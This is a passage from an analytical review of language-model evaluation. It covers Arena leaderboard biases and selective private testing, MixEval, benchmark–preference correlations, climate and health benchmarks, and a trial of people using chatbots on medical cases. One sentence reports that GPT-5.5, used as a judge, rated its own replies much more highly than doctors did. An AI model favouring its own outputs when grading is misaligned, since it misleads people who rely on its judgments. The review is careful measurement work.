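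Voters' random mistakes do little harm to a ranking, because they average out over thousands of votes. They mostly make the gaps between models look smaller. Arena's voters picked GPT-4 Turbo in 81% of its battles against Llama-2-13B, while the two students picked it in 87% and 89%. A preference that most voters share, such as for long or well-formatted replies, doesn't average out.

There is some sign that Arena voters prefer longer replies. Across the 14 models in the WildBench comparison, a model's average reply length correlated with its Arena score at 0.55. This may be because better models write more, though. Length is also far from decisive, since Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B wrote replies of almost identical average length on WildBench but had Arena scores 143 points apart.

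### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of who gets to use Arena and how. It combines data on 2 million battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They found that some companies could test many unreleased versions of a model on the site and publish only one version's score. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4, Google tested 10 in early 2025, and academic labs tested none.

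Picking the highest of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because each score includes some luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between those.

Arena, as the company now calls itself, replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That's true, but a company can exploit that noise by trying 27 times and keeping the best result.

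The two sides disagree about how much this helps. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. These figures can't both be right under the same assumptions. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes come in.

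Rough arithmetic supports Arena on the effect of luck alone. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 6 points. If 50 identical versions were tested this way, the highest score would be about 14 points too high on average. A lead of 11 points means winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%, which matters only where models have similar scores.

If the versions really differ, the gain can be larger, and voters do prefer the version that wins. Arena says that helping companies find their best model is good. But the best version for Arena's voters may not be the best for other people. According to Surge AI, Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for the leaderboard, and it didn't give the time when asked "what time is it?" but replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis.

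Companies also learn from the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. Arena complained that the paper undercounted open models, which it says make up 40.9%. The paper's later figures are 29.7% for open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and 8.9% for fully open-source ones. These add up to 38.6%, so the two sides now nearly agree. Arena also says it shows the best models more often, whoever built them, to improve the site for users.

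To measure how the data affects performance, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different amounts of it. They compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard and also tested each copy on MMLU.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copy that scored lowest on users' prompts had the highest score on MMLU. Singh and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that the model learned the peculiarities of Arena rather than how to be more useful. It had some opportunity to do so, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word the next month. But the model may also have learned something that users in general want, which MMLU's multiple-choice questions wouldn't reveal. Testing the copies on prompts from another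 site, such as those in WildBench, would help separate the two explanations. Arena objects that Arena-Hard uses a model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show a gain in human votes.

Another problem is that the mix of prompts changes over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Meanwhile, models left Arena. It officially listed 47 as retired, but Singh and colleagues count 205 that had almost stopped appearing without any announcement. The Bradley-Terry formula gives each model a single strength, whatever people ask it. A model that left early therefore has a score based mostly on English prompts, while its successors also had to answer many in Russian and Chinese. In a simulation with four imaginary models, removing one halfway through, as the mix of tasks shifted, altered the final order.

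Arena denies that it had a secret policy or gave large companies special treatment. It says it published its rules on testing in March 2024 and helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. It also promised to state openly that any developer can test several versions and to mark the models it retires. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would call the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that Arena's first replies had not addressed the main point, which is that hiding the other scores rewards companies for gaming the system.

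*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October. Arena now measures factual accuracy and how well agents do tasks such as coding and document analysis, as well as collecting preference votes. These additions address two of the complaints about voting. However, the paid service creates a conflict of interest, because Arena ranks its own customers.

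### How MixEval imitates Arena with old benchmark questions

Ni and colleagues wanted a ranking like Arena's without voters or the cost of a strong model judge. Their idea was to let real questions from the web decide which existing benchmark items to use. They built MixEval in four steps:

1. They trained an open model, Vicuna 33B, to recognise questions in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It found 2 million. GPT-4 Turbo then filtered out mistakes and anything that involved more than text.
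2. They gathered items from 18 benchmarks with reference answers, including MMLU, TriviaQA, GSM8K and GPQA.
3. A program turned each web question and each benchmark item into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. For each web question in a sample, the program picked the benchmark item with the most similar embedding. This produced a test of 4,000 items.

The program measures similarity by the dot product, as in the learned retrieval that Lee and colleagues tested on Wikipedia. It first scales every list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. The dot product is then 1 for two identical lists and gets lower the more they differ. For example, if each list had two numbers, a web question at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 with an item at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 with an item at (1, 0), so the program would pick the first item.

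MixEval-Hard is a 1,000-item subset of MixEval. Ni and colleagues scored each item's difficulty by how many models had got it wrong, giving more weight to errors by better models. They then drew items at random, favoring harder ones, and rejected draws that would have shifted the mix of topics too far from that of the full set.

The rank correlation with Arena was 0.93 for MixEval and 0.96 for MixEval-Hard. Ni and colleagues also compared Arena with ordinary benchmarks, using scores from public leaderboards. Ten of the 13 benchmarks on general subjects had a correlation above 0.5, but only 1 of the 8 specialised ones did. Ni and colleagues conclude that a test needs to cover a broad range of subjects to predict people's preferences.

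Breadth can't be the whole explanation. GSM8K consists only of school word problems made up by paid writers, yet its correlation with Arena was 0.78. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google because they wanted to know the answers. Its topics are much closer to those of real queries, but its correlation was only 0.37. The motive for asking was therefore a poor guide to which test would predict the votes. One likely reason for BoolQ's lower correlation is that guessing gets half of the questions right, which leaves less room to tell models apart. GSM8K requires several steps of arithmetic, and a model that can do this is probably also better at many other things.

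Matching improved the correlation for each of the ten benchmarks that Ni and colleagues checked, even though the selected items cover fewer topics than the full benchmark. Mixing the benchmarks in equal amounts, or in MixEval's proportions but with random items, worked less well, so the choice of individual items matters. Ni and colleagues suspect that difficulty is part of the reason, but they don't know exactly what the matching selects for.

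### What matching can't repair

Matching can correct the mix of topics in a test. If people on the web ask about health more often than benchmark writers do, MixEval will include more health questions. In the terms of the first section, with topics as the types, matching brings the shares bₖ closer to uₖ.

But the program can choose only from its collection, where every item has a reference answer, so it replaces an open request with a closed question on a similar subject. For the WildChat user who wanted a web page for splitting a bill, it might choose a word problem about sharing the cost of a meal. A model could solve that problem and still write a page that doesn't work. Apart from similarity, the program restricts matches only by the length of any accompanying text, so it returns the nearest item even when nothing in the collection is close.

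TriviaQA supplies 31% of the items in the finished test, MMLU 21%, and DROP, a reading test, another 12%. So almost two-thirds of a test modeled on users' questions consists of trivia, exam questions and reading comprehension. The users' questions also come from a narrower source than "real user queries" suggests, because they were taken from web pages, where people write different things than they type into a private chat.

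MixEval's high correlation with Arena is therefore surprising. MixEval contains no requests for an essay, a plan or advice, yet it ranks models in nearly the same order as Arena voters, who can ask for all three. Either closed questions measure most of what voters care about, or something else makes the same models do well on both.

### Ordinary benchmarks and human preference

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, make the strongest claim that ordinary benchmarks are enough. They tested Meta's four Llama 2 chat models (7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters) on 160 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks, including GSM8K, SQuAD and Natural Questions. They also paid 2,104 people to compare the models' replies with GPT-3.5's on 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people rated each pair of replies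 on a seven-point scale.

The prompts covered common uses that the researchers had listed. They included a question about how to make minestrone soup and a request for a friendlier way to say "I need you to stop parking in my space". The prompts resemble what people ask chatbots, but they don't come from a query log.

In every broad area, from factual questions to writing and code, models with higher average benchmark scores tended to get higher ratings from people. Some finer categories were exceptions. Ratings for safety, and for handling prompts meant to elicit dishonest or harmful replies, tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to manipulate, or that the safety tests are poor. Ratings for help with language and for open question answering had little relation to most benchmarks. The parking request belongs to one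 of these two groups.

The main weakness is that there were only four models, all from one family and differing mainly in size. Larger models usually do better at almost everything, so almost any two tests will rank them similarly. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so if all 160 benchmarks had ranked them at random, about seven would have matched people's ranking exactly.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that three underlying dimensions account for all the correlations between benchmarks and ratings. They could not have found a fourth, because they used only four models, and four scores can vary in only three independent ways once their average is subtracted. The more informative finding is that one dimension, which they call "general ability", was much more important than the other two.

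They then predicted each model's ratings from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to the other three models. The predictions were close, but a formula based only on the models' sizes might have done as well. The study shows that benchmarks can rank small models against large ones as people do, but it can't show whether benchmarks would correctly rank two rival models of similar size.

Ni and colleagues' comparison is better evidence on that point, because it covers dozens of models from many companies. Benchmarks that agree with Arena also tend to agree with one another, as one would expect if they all reflect general ability. There are also signs of narrower skills. MBPP, a programming test, correlates at 0.83 with HumanEval, another programming test, but at only 0.28 with Arena, even though many programmers vote there.

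### Why close models are the exception

A simple formula shows how the order of models can stay the same while their scores change a lot. Let gᵢ be the general ability of model i. Its score on test j is then

sᵢⱼ = μⱼ + λⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where μⱼ is how easy the test is, λⱼ is how much general ability matters on it, and eᵢⱼ is whatever makes this model unusually good or bad at this test, such as a pleasant tone or practice at multiple-choice questions. When two models take the same test, μⱼ cancels out of the difference between them. It can therefore change every score without changing the order.

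In this invented example, an exam has μ = 60 and λ = 1, while users' requests have μ = 40 and λ = 0.5. Models Q and R each have a 3-point advantage on users' requests.

| | General ability | Score on the exam | Score in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model P | 30 | 90 | 55 |
| Model Q | 28 | 88 | 57 |
| Model R | 10 | 70 | 48 |

The exam correctly ranks R last, because a 3-point knack can't make up for a 20-point gap in ability. It reverses P and Q, which are so close that the knack decides their order. It also overstates how well every model does in use by 22 to 35 points. The exam can therefore be used here to avoid the weakest model, but not to estimate how often users get a good reply.

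The same reasoning explains why a high correlation across many models says little about the best ones. Suppose general ability counts equally on two tests and the models' special strengths are unrelated. The correlation between the tests is then

V_g / (V_g + V_e)

where V_g is the variance of general ability among the models and V_e is the variance of the special strengths. If general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points and the special strengths one of 5, the correlation is 400/425, or 0.94. Among similar models, whose general ability has a standard deviation of only 3 points, it falls to 9/34, or 0.26, although the tests haven't changed.

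Ni and colleagues' results follow this pattern. The models they evaluated have Arena scores from 927 (MPT-7B) to 1287 (GPT-4o). The next table shows only the five models with the highest Arena scores.

| | Arena | MixEval | MixEval-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1287 | 87.9 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1258 | 84.2 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1256 | 88.8 | 62.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1248 | 88.1 | 63.5 |
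| Yi-Large | 1239 | 84.4 | 56.8 |

Across these five models, the rank correlation with Arena is 0.6 for MixEval-Hard and −0.1 for MixEval. Five is too few for a precise figure, and some of the disagreement is noise. Second and fourth place on Arena are only 10 points apart, so voters would prefer Gemini to Claude about 51% of the time. On MixEval the top three are within a point of each other, less than the average difference Wang and colleagues found between a model's API and its chat interface.

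The table also shows that the absolute scores mean little. GPT-4o got 88% on MixEval and 65% on MixEval-Hard, although the two tests cover similar topics and draw on the same collection of items. Neither score is the share of people's requests that GPT-4o handled well.

Noise is less likely to explain the difference between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both scored 79.7 on MixEval, and they were 0.2 points apart on MixEval-Hard. On Arena, Haiku led by 76 points, so voters would have chosen it about 61% of the time. They may have liked its writing, its manner or its code, and MixEval measures little of that because it consists mostly of trivia and exam questions.

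## Climate and health questions: test sets compared with what people need

Test questions and chatbot queries cover different subjects, which may explain other differences between them. For example, chemistry questions, unlike career questions, tend to have one right answer, so a test full of chemistry questions will look closed-ended. Comparing questions within a single subject helps separate the effect of subject from other causes, and researchers have now done this for climate change and health.

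### Climate questions from users and from textbooks

Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026) collected 6,070 queries about climate change for *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*. They used a model to find 1,706 in WildChat and 1,331 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, keeping only the first message of each conversation. The other 3,033 are questions that members of the French public asked ClimateQ&A, a climate chatbot. One person asked whether nuclear power can be sustainable when its waste is so hard to manage.

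They compared these queries with ClimaQA, a benchmark of graduate-level climate science. Language models generated its 3,083 questions from textbooks, and experts annotated 540 of them. In one item, the model being tested must supply the word missing from a sentence about how certain organic compounds form in the air.

GPT-5-mini labelled each question with up to three topics from a list of 25, up to three intents (what the asker wants to achieve) and up to three suitable forms of answer. The first label counts most, so if a question has three topics, they get weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. Adding up the weights gives each topic's share of a collection.

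Liu and colleagues compared the shares using cosine similarity, the scaled dot product that MixEval uses to match questions. This invented example has three topics.

| | Science | Policy | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First log | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Second log | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Benchmark | 90% | 10% | 0% |

The dot product of the two logs is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.35. Dividing this by the lengths of both lists (0.616 and 0.583, each the square root of the sum of the list's squared values) gives a similarity of 0.97. The first log and the benchmark score 0.41, and two collections with no topic in common would score 0. Two logs with a high score can still differ, and a tenth of the questions in one of these logs would have to change topic for the two to match.

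The three sources of real questions covered similar topics, with similarity scores of 0.94 to 0.98, even though a specialised French chatbot and two general ones probably attract different people. ClimaQA's topics were very different from all three. Its share of questions on atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher than the users' share, and it had almost nothing on climate policy or the switch to cleaner energy, which users often asked about. At least 63 of every 100 ClimaQA questions would therefore have to change topic to match the users' mix. The corresponding figure for Quriosity's chatbot queries and its six test sets was 52, but that comparison used much broader subject areas.

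Fact lookup accounted for about 60% of intents in ClimaQA, about 40 percentage points more than among users, who more often wanted advice or a piece of writing. Most ClimaQA questions also called for a single value, a brief statement or a choice among options, while most user queries called for paragraphs or lists.

The differences in intent and form remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at questions on atmospheric science, so ClimaQA's narrow choice of topics doesn't explain them. Reweighting ClimaQA's questions to match users' topics would still leave a test made up mostly of fact lookups.

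Part of the difference in form comes from how the answer formats were assigned. GPT-5-mini judged what kind of answer would suit each user query, while the researchers used ClimaQA's own answer format for its questions. One ClimaQA question, about how low clouds over the Arctic affect the Earth's energy budget, counts as multiple choice because it came with options. If a user had typed the same words, the model would probably have chosen "paragraph". The intent labels are also debatable. This question counts as a fact lookup, although "reasoning" would fit at least as well.

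Six people checked the labels on a sample of 150 texts, but only 30 of those came from ClimaQA and 45 from the three query sources. On average, the model and a person agreed on 71% of the topic labels that either of them gave a text, 74% of the intent labels and 78% of the form labels. That much disagreement makes the exact figures uncertain, but it is unlikely to have produced gaps of 40 and 63 points.

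A bigger limitation is that ClimaQA is the only benchmark in the comparison. Its makers set out to test graduate-level science, so it predictably lacks requests such as help with a letter about recycling. The results are good evidence that a high ClimaQA score is a poor measure of how well a model discusses climate policy, but weak evidence about climate benchmarks in general. Liu and colleagues also didn't score any models, so nobody knows whether a test that matched users' questions would rank models differently.

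User queries come without reference answers, so Liu and colleagues looked for a source of realistic material that would be easier to use. They suggest drawing benchmark questions from the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose topics had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.86 with the three sets of chatbot queries. This would improve the mix of topics, though public awareness and communication take up a smaller share of the IPCC assessment than of user queries. It wouldn't fix the mix of intents, because a model can write fact lookups from an IPCC report as easily as from a textbook.

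### Six health benchmarks

In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues at Apple (2026) examined six public benchmarks of health questions. They removed questions that seemed to come from health professionals, which left 18,707. They used GPT-5.2 to label most of these on 16 fields, such as the asker's aim, the level of risk and whether the question included test results. They used simple rules to label the 3,271 prompts about sleep and fitness, which came from invented cases with data from wearable devices.

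The next table gives percentages of questions. The search-style column combines HealthSearchQA and MashQA, whose questions have a median length of seven or eight words. MedRedQA consists of posts that people wrote to doctors on a public forum, and their median length is 150 words. The last column includes the sleep and fitness prompts.

| | Search-style | MedRedQA | HealthBench | All six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
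| Includes laboratory results | 0.0 | 17.7 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Includes an imaging report | 0.0 | 13.0 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Includes text copied from medical records | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Managing a long-term condition | 2.7 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Prevention and screening | 1.9 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 2.7 |
| High risk | 0.2 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 4.6 |
| Mentions suicidal thoughts | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Rajkomar and colleagues conclude that long-term conditions and prevention are badly underrepresented. They compare against a national survey of visits to US doctors' offices, where long-term conditions were the main reason for 39% of visits and prevention for 23%. They give no figure for how common questions about laboratory results, imaging, medical records and suicidal thoughts should be.

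Doctor visits measure clinical need, which can differ a lot from what people ask a chatbot. Someone with high blood pressure may see a doctor several times a year to have it measured and to renew a prescription, neither of which a chatbot can do. The categories also don't quite match, since a question about the side effects of a diabetes drug would count as a medication question, while a visit about the same problem could count as care for a long-term condition.

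The paper also cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations on Microsoft's Copilot, which found that nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or managing a condition. These two topics make up about 30% of questions in the six benchmarks. The definitions may differ, but the comparison shows no obvious shortage of such questions in the benchmarks, and there may be too many. Long-term conditions alone must account for less than 20% of the Copilot conversations, which is at most about half their share of office visits.

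The forum posts in MedRedQA may be the paper's best evidence of what people ask when they have room to explain. Laboratory results are eight times as common in them as in HealthBench. People who post to a forum of doctors may have more complicated problems than the average chatbot user, but they wrote because they wanted help.

Rajkomar and colleagues report that only 4.6% of questions concern people over 65. But the labeling counted a person as an ordinary adult unless the question gave some clue to their age, so a 70-year-old who asked only about back pain would not be in the 4.6%.

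A test needs enough examples of rare but dangerous situations to measure how well a model handles them, even if that makes them far more common in the test than in ordinary use. The newer group of benchmarks, which includes HealthBench's conversations, has only nine questions that mention suicidal thoughts. A model that mishandled 28% of such messages would still have a one in twenty chance of getting all nine right. Testing for this danger requires hundreds of cases.

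Two doctors checked the model's labels for 80 HealthBench questions and found about 97% of the labels reasonable. The test was lenient because the doctors saw each label before judging it. It covered only risk, aim and topic, and it left out the forum posts, which contain most of the laboratory results.

A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research, objected that the paper never tests whether models do worse on the neglected kinds of question. Rajkomar and colleagues reply in the paper itself that they are making a more basic point, that the benchmarks provide no evidence about these categories "at all". That is too strong, since the six benchmarks contain 981 questions with laboratory results and 1,037 about managing a condition. Those are enough to calculate a separate score for each category, which would be more useful to a patient with a blood test result than an average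 over all the questions.

### HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop it. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model being tested writes the next reply.

A rubric, or list of criteria specific to that conversation, replaces the reference answer. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a grader marks it as met or not met. The score is the total divided by the most points available. Suppose a rubric for a message about chest pain gives 8 points for advising an emergency call and 4 for asking about other symptoms, and deducts 6 for recommending a home remedy. A reply that advises the call but also recommends the remedy gets 2 points out of 12, or 17%.

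According to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models generated most of the HealthBench conversations, and the rest include attempts to provoke bad answers and prompts based on web searches. Rajkomar and colleagues likewise describe the users as simulated. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* calls the conversations "real-world", which is misleading. HealthBench's task is closer to real use than a licensing exam's, because the model has to write a reply and about 40% of the consumer conversations have several turns, but its content is mostly model-generated imitation of what people would say.

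Rubrics also have weaknesses. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that the people who wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria didn't explain why one matters more than another. Long checklists also favor long replies. ClinConsensus, a Chinese benchmark, has 30 criteria per case. Doctors wrote answers to 285 of its cases, and other doctors judged that those answers met only 34% of the criteria on average. The 11 models in the paper met 40% to 52%, according to a model grader. Because the graders differed, these scores are a poor comparison of doctors and models, but a doctor's answer can evidently miss most of a checklist that other doctors wrote.

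A newer version, HealthBench Professional, does draw on real chatbot use, but by clinicians. *MDIA* (2026) reports that the benchmark's 525 tasks came from 15,079 clinician conversations. OpenAI kept about one in 29, including some that try to trip the model up, so the tasks don't reflect the mix of questions clinicians asked. The scoring now adjusts for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). *MDIA* also warns that a company that sells models has a conflict of interest when it issues the benchmark.

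### Doctors' own queries

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether real queries change the ranking of medical chatbots. The study used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, and 187 from HealthBench. Practicing doctors in the relevant specialties compared pairs of replies from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing which system had written them.

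OpenEvidence came first on both sets. On accuracy, its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points on the real queries and by 14.1 points on HealthBench. The smaller lead on HealthBench might mean that the benchmark misses something doctors care about, or it might be due to chance. The HealthBench sample was small, and a rough calculation from the published margins suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two leads about one time in ten.

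OpenEvidence supplied the real queries and sent out the surveys, and its developers had tuned the product for the people who ask such questions. It is therefore a little surprising that its lead didn't shrink more on someone else's benchmark. About half of the doctors had OpenEvidence accounts. Account holders rated it more favorably, but it also won among doctors without accounts.

Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes another comparison, published in *Nature Medicine*, in which general models beat specialised medical tools on popular benchmarks, including HealthBench. OpenEvidence complained that HealthBench rewards arbitrary points of style, and that one of its replies scored 20% worse for lacking a particular email header. Kucharski notes that the company had earlier advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam, and wonders whether it would have called the exam unrepresentative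 if its tool had done badly.

The grading method may have affected the ranking more than whether the questions were real. OpenEvidence lost on HealthBench when a rubric decided the score, but won when doctors compared replies to the benchmark's questions. The two papers tested different versions of the models, so this isn't a clean comparison.

Model judges aren't a safe replacement for the doctors. When Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the same comparisons, the models mostly agreed with the doctors about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 rated its own replies much more highly than the doctors did.

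### What better questions can't measure

Every score discussed so far in this section measures the model's reply, but a patient also has to understand the reply and act on it. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* that this is why better test items alone can't close the gap between benchmark scores and results in use.

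The assumptions behind a benchmark can be divided into task assumptions and outcome assumptions. Task assumptions are about the conversation, for example that users describe their symptoms as fully as a doctor would. Researchers can check these by collecting real conversations, then improve the benchmark. Outcome assumptions are about what happens after the conversation, for example that people follow good advice. To check these, researchers have to observe what people do.

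To estimate how much each kind matters, Raman and colleagues reanalysed a trial in which members of the public asked chatbots about symptoms. They changed one condition at a time.

| Condition | Correct diagnosis | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model answers a doctor's complete description | 95% | |
| Model answers a single message written by a patient | 83% | 12 points |
| Model talks with the patient over several messages | 64% | 19 points |
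| Patient names the condition after the conversation | 34% | 30 points |

The first two falls, which total 31 points, are part of what the first section called the asking effect. A benchmark with patients' own messages and longer conversations could capture them. That formula does not include the last 30 points, because it covers only the quality of the reply. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), a shorter version for general readers, gives the example of a model that correctly identifies appendicitis in a patient who then dismisses the advice.

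The even split between the two kinds may not be typical, because it comes from one trial. The size of each step could also change if the researchers took the steps in a different order. The last 30 points are the remainder, so they include anything the first two steps failed to capture. On the trial's other measure, choosing the right level of care, the total fall was only 12 points, from 56% to 44%.

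The last step also depends partly on the model. A model that lists six possible conditions leaves the patient more room for error than one that names the most likely condition and explains why. A benchmark could reward clear replies of that kind, but only a study with patients could establish whether they led to better decisions.

In other studies, people did not benefit from good advice. Raman and colleagues cite one in which health workers' notes looked better after help from a model, but the workers were no better at deciding which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. Kucharski describes another, of almost 1,500 clinic visits in Kenya, in which 99% of a model's recommendations agreed with local guidelines. Clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggested edits to their notes, and when they acted on its advice, they were more likely to adopt harmful recommendations than beneficial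 ones.

Raman and colleagues propose that every benchmark come with a "BenchmarkCard" stating who wrote the questions, whether they contain all the necessary information, and whether the score treats the model's answer as the final decision. A hospital could compare the card with its own plans, test the task assumptions on a sample of real conversations, and run a trial only for the outcome assumptions that matter most. Raman and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards lead anyone to choose a better model.

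## Test questions put by real people and through chatbot products

The trial that Raman and colleagues reanalysed is one of a group of experiments that keep the problem fixed and change who puts it to the model, or through which program. Because the questions are the same, a gap in the scores can't come from a different mix of questions. It can come only from the asking effect and from what people do with the reply.

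### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten invented medical cases to 1,298 UK adults. Each case addressed the reader as the patient and mixed the important symptoms with irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history. Participants had to choose a level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind.

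The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 responses.

Doctors supplied the reference answers. Three of them revised the cases until they agreed on the right level of care. Four others, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering, and the researchers merged their lists. A response counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the merged list.

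The table gives percentages of responses.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model reads the case and names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| A relevant condition comes up in the chat with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant then names a relevant condition | 34.5 or less | 34.5 or less | 34.5 or less |
| Model reads the case and picks the right level of care | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
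| Participant picks the right level of care | 44.2 or less | 44.2 or less | 44.2 or less |

The chatbots could identify the problem 95% of the time, but people who used them were worse at naming a condition than the control group, who used web search. More than 40% of the control group got one right, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. All four groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care.

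The fall from 95% to 34% is probably somewhat exaggerated. The scoring doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so it favors long lists. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model answering alone may well have named more. The comparison with the control group doesn't have this problem, because the same rule applied to everyone.

In the same trial, Llama 3 was best at naming conditions when it read the cases itself, Command R+ mentioned a relevant one most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users ended up naming the most. The differences between the models in conversation are within the margins of error, so the change in ranking may be due to chance. But the models' differences in choosing a level of care did shrink when people used them. GPT-4o led Llama 3 by 16 points when both read the cases directly. The published test statistics imply that each group of users was within about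 two points of the control group, so GPT-4o's users and Llama 3's were at most about four points apart.

### Where the information got lost

Averaged over the three models, the share of correct answers fell by about 26 points when participants did the describing, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's final answer. (Raman and colleagues' reanalysis put the middle figure a little lower, at 64% instead of 69%.)

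To find out what went wrong in the conversations, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones case didn't tell the chatbot how bad the pain was, where it was or how often it came. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), those details would probably have led the chatbot to the right diagnosis.

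The best-known example involves two people with the same case, a bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to get emergency care. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. The second person had left out an important fact, although Science News presents the difference as a small change in wording with a large effect. A headache that starts suddenly is one of the main signs of this kind of bleed, so a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

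The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia" in a participant's message, though those words had little to do with the case. In two conversations the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details.

The second loss happened after the model replied. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants wrote down at the end, 38.7% were correct, so people chose from the suggestions only slightly better than chance. Two participants seem to have relied on the chatbot's manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

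Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the same ten conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The models' scores had little relation to how well people did on the matching case. In several instances, a model got more than 80% of the exam questions right while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer. Small samples partly explain the lack of correlation, since MedQA had only 6 matching questions on tinnitus and 10 on the brain bleed, but the gap between the models' scores and their users' is too large to explain that way.

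It is hard to judge how far the results apply to real patients. A person with gallstones knows where it hurts, while participants had to find that detail in a page of text about someone else, so they probably left out more than real patients would. But participants weren't frightened or in pain, and they had the whole description in front of them.

A more obvious limitation is the age of the models. Participants used them between August and October 2024, and by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, OpenAI had released several newer versions. Newer models may get more information from the same users. According to an OpenAI figure quoted in the Star, current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the version in the trial. The right questions could reduce the first loss, but the figure doesn't measure how often diagnoses are correct. Follow-up questions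 would have less effect on the second loss, which depends on how clearly the model commits to an answer. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit.

### ChatBench: exam questions with and without a person

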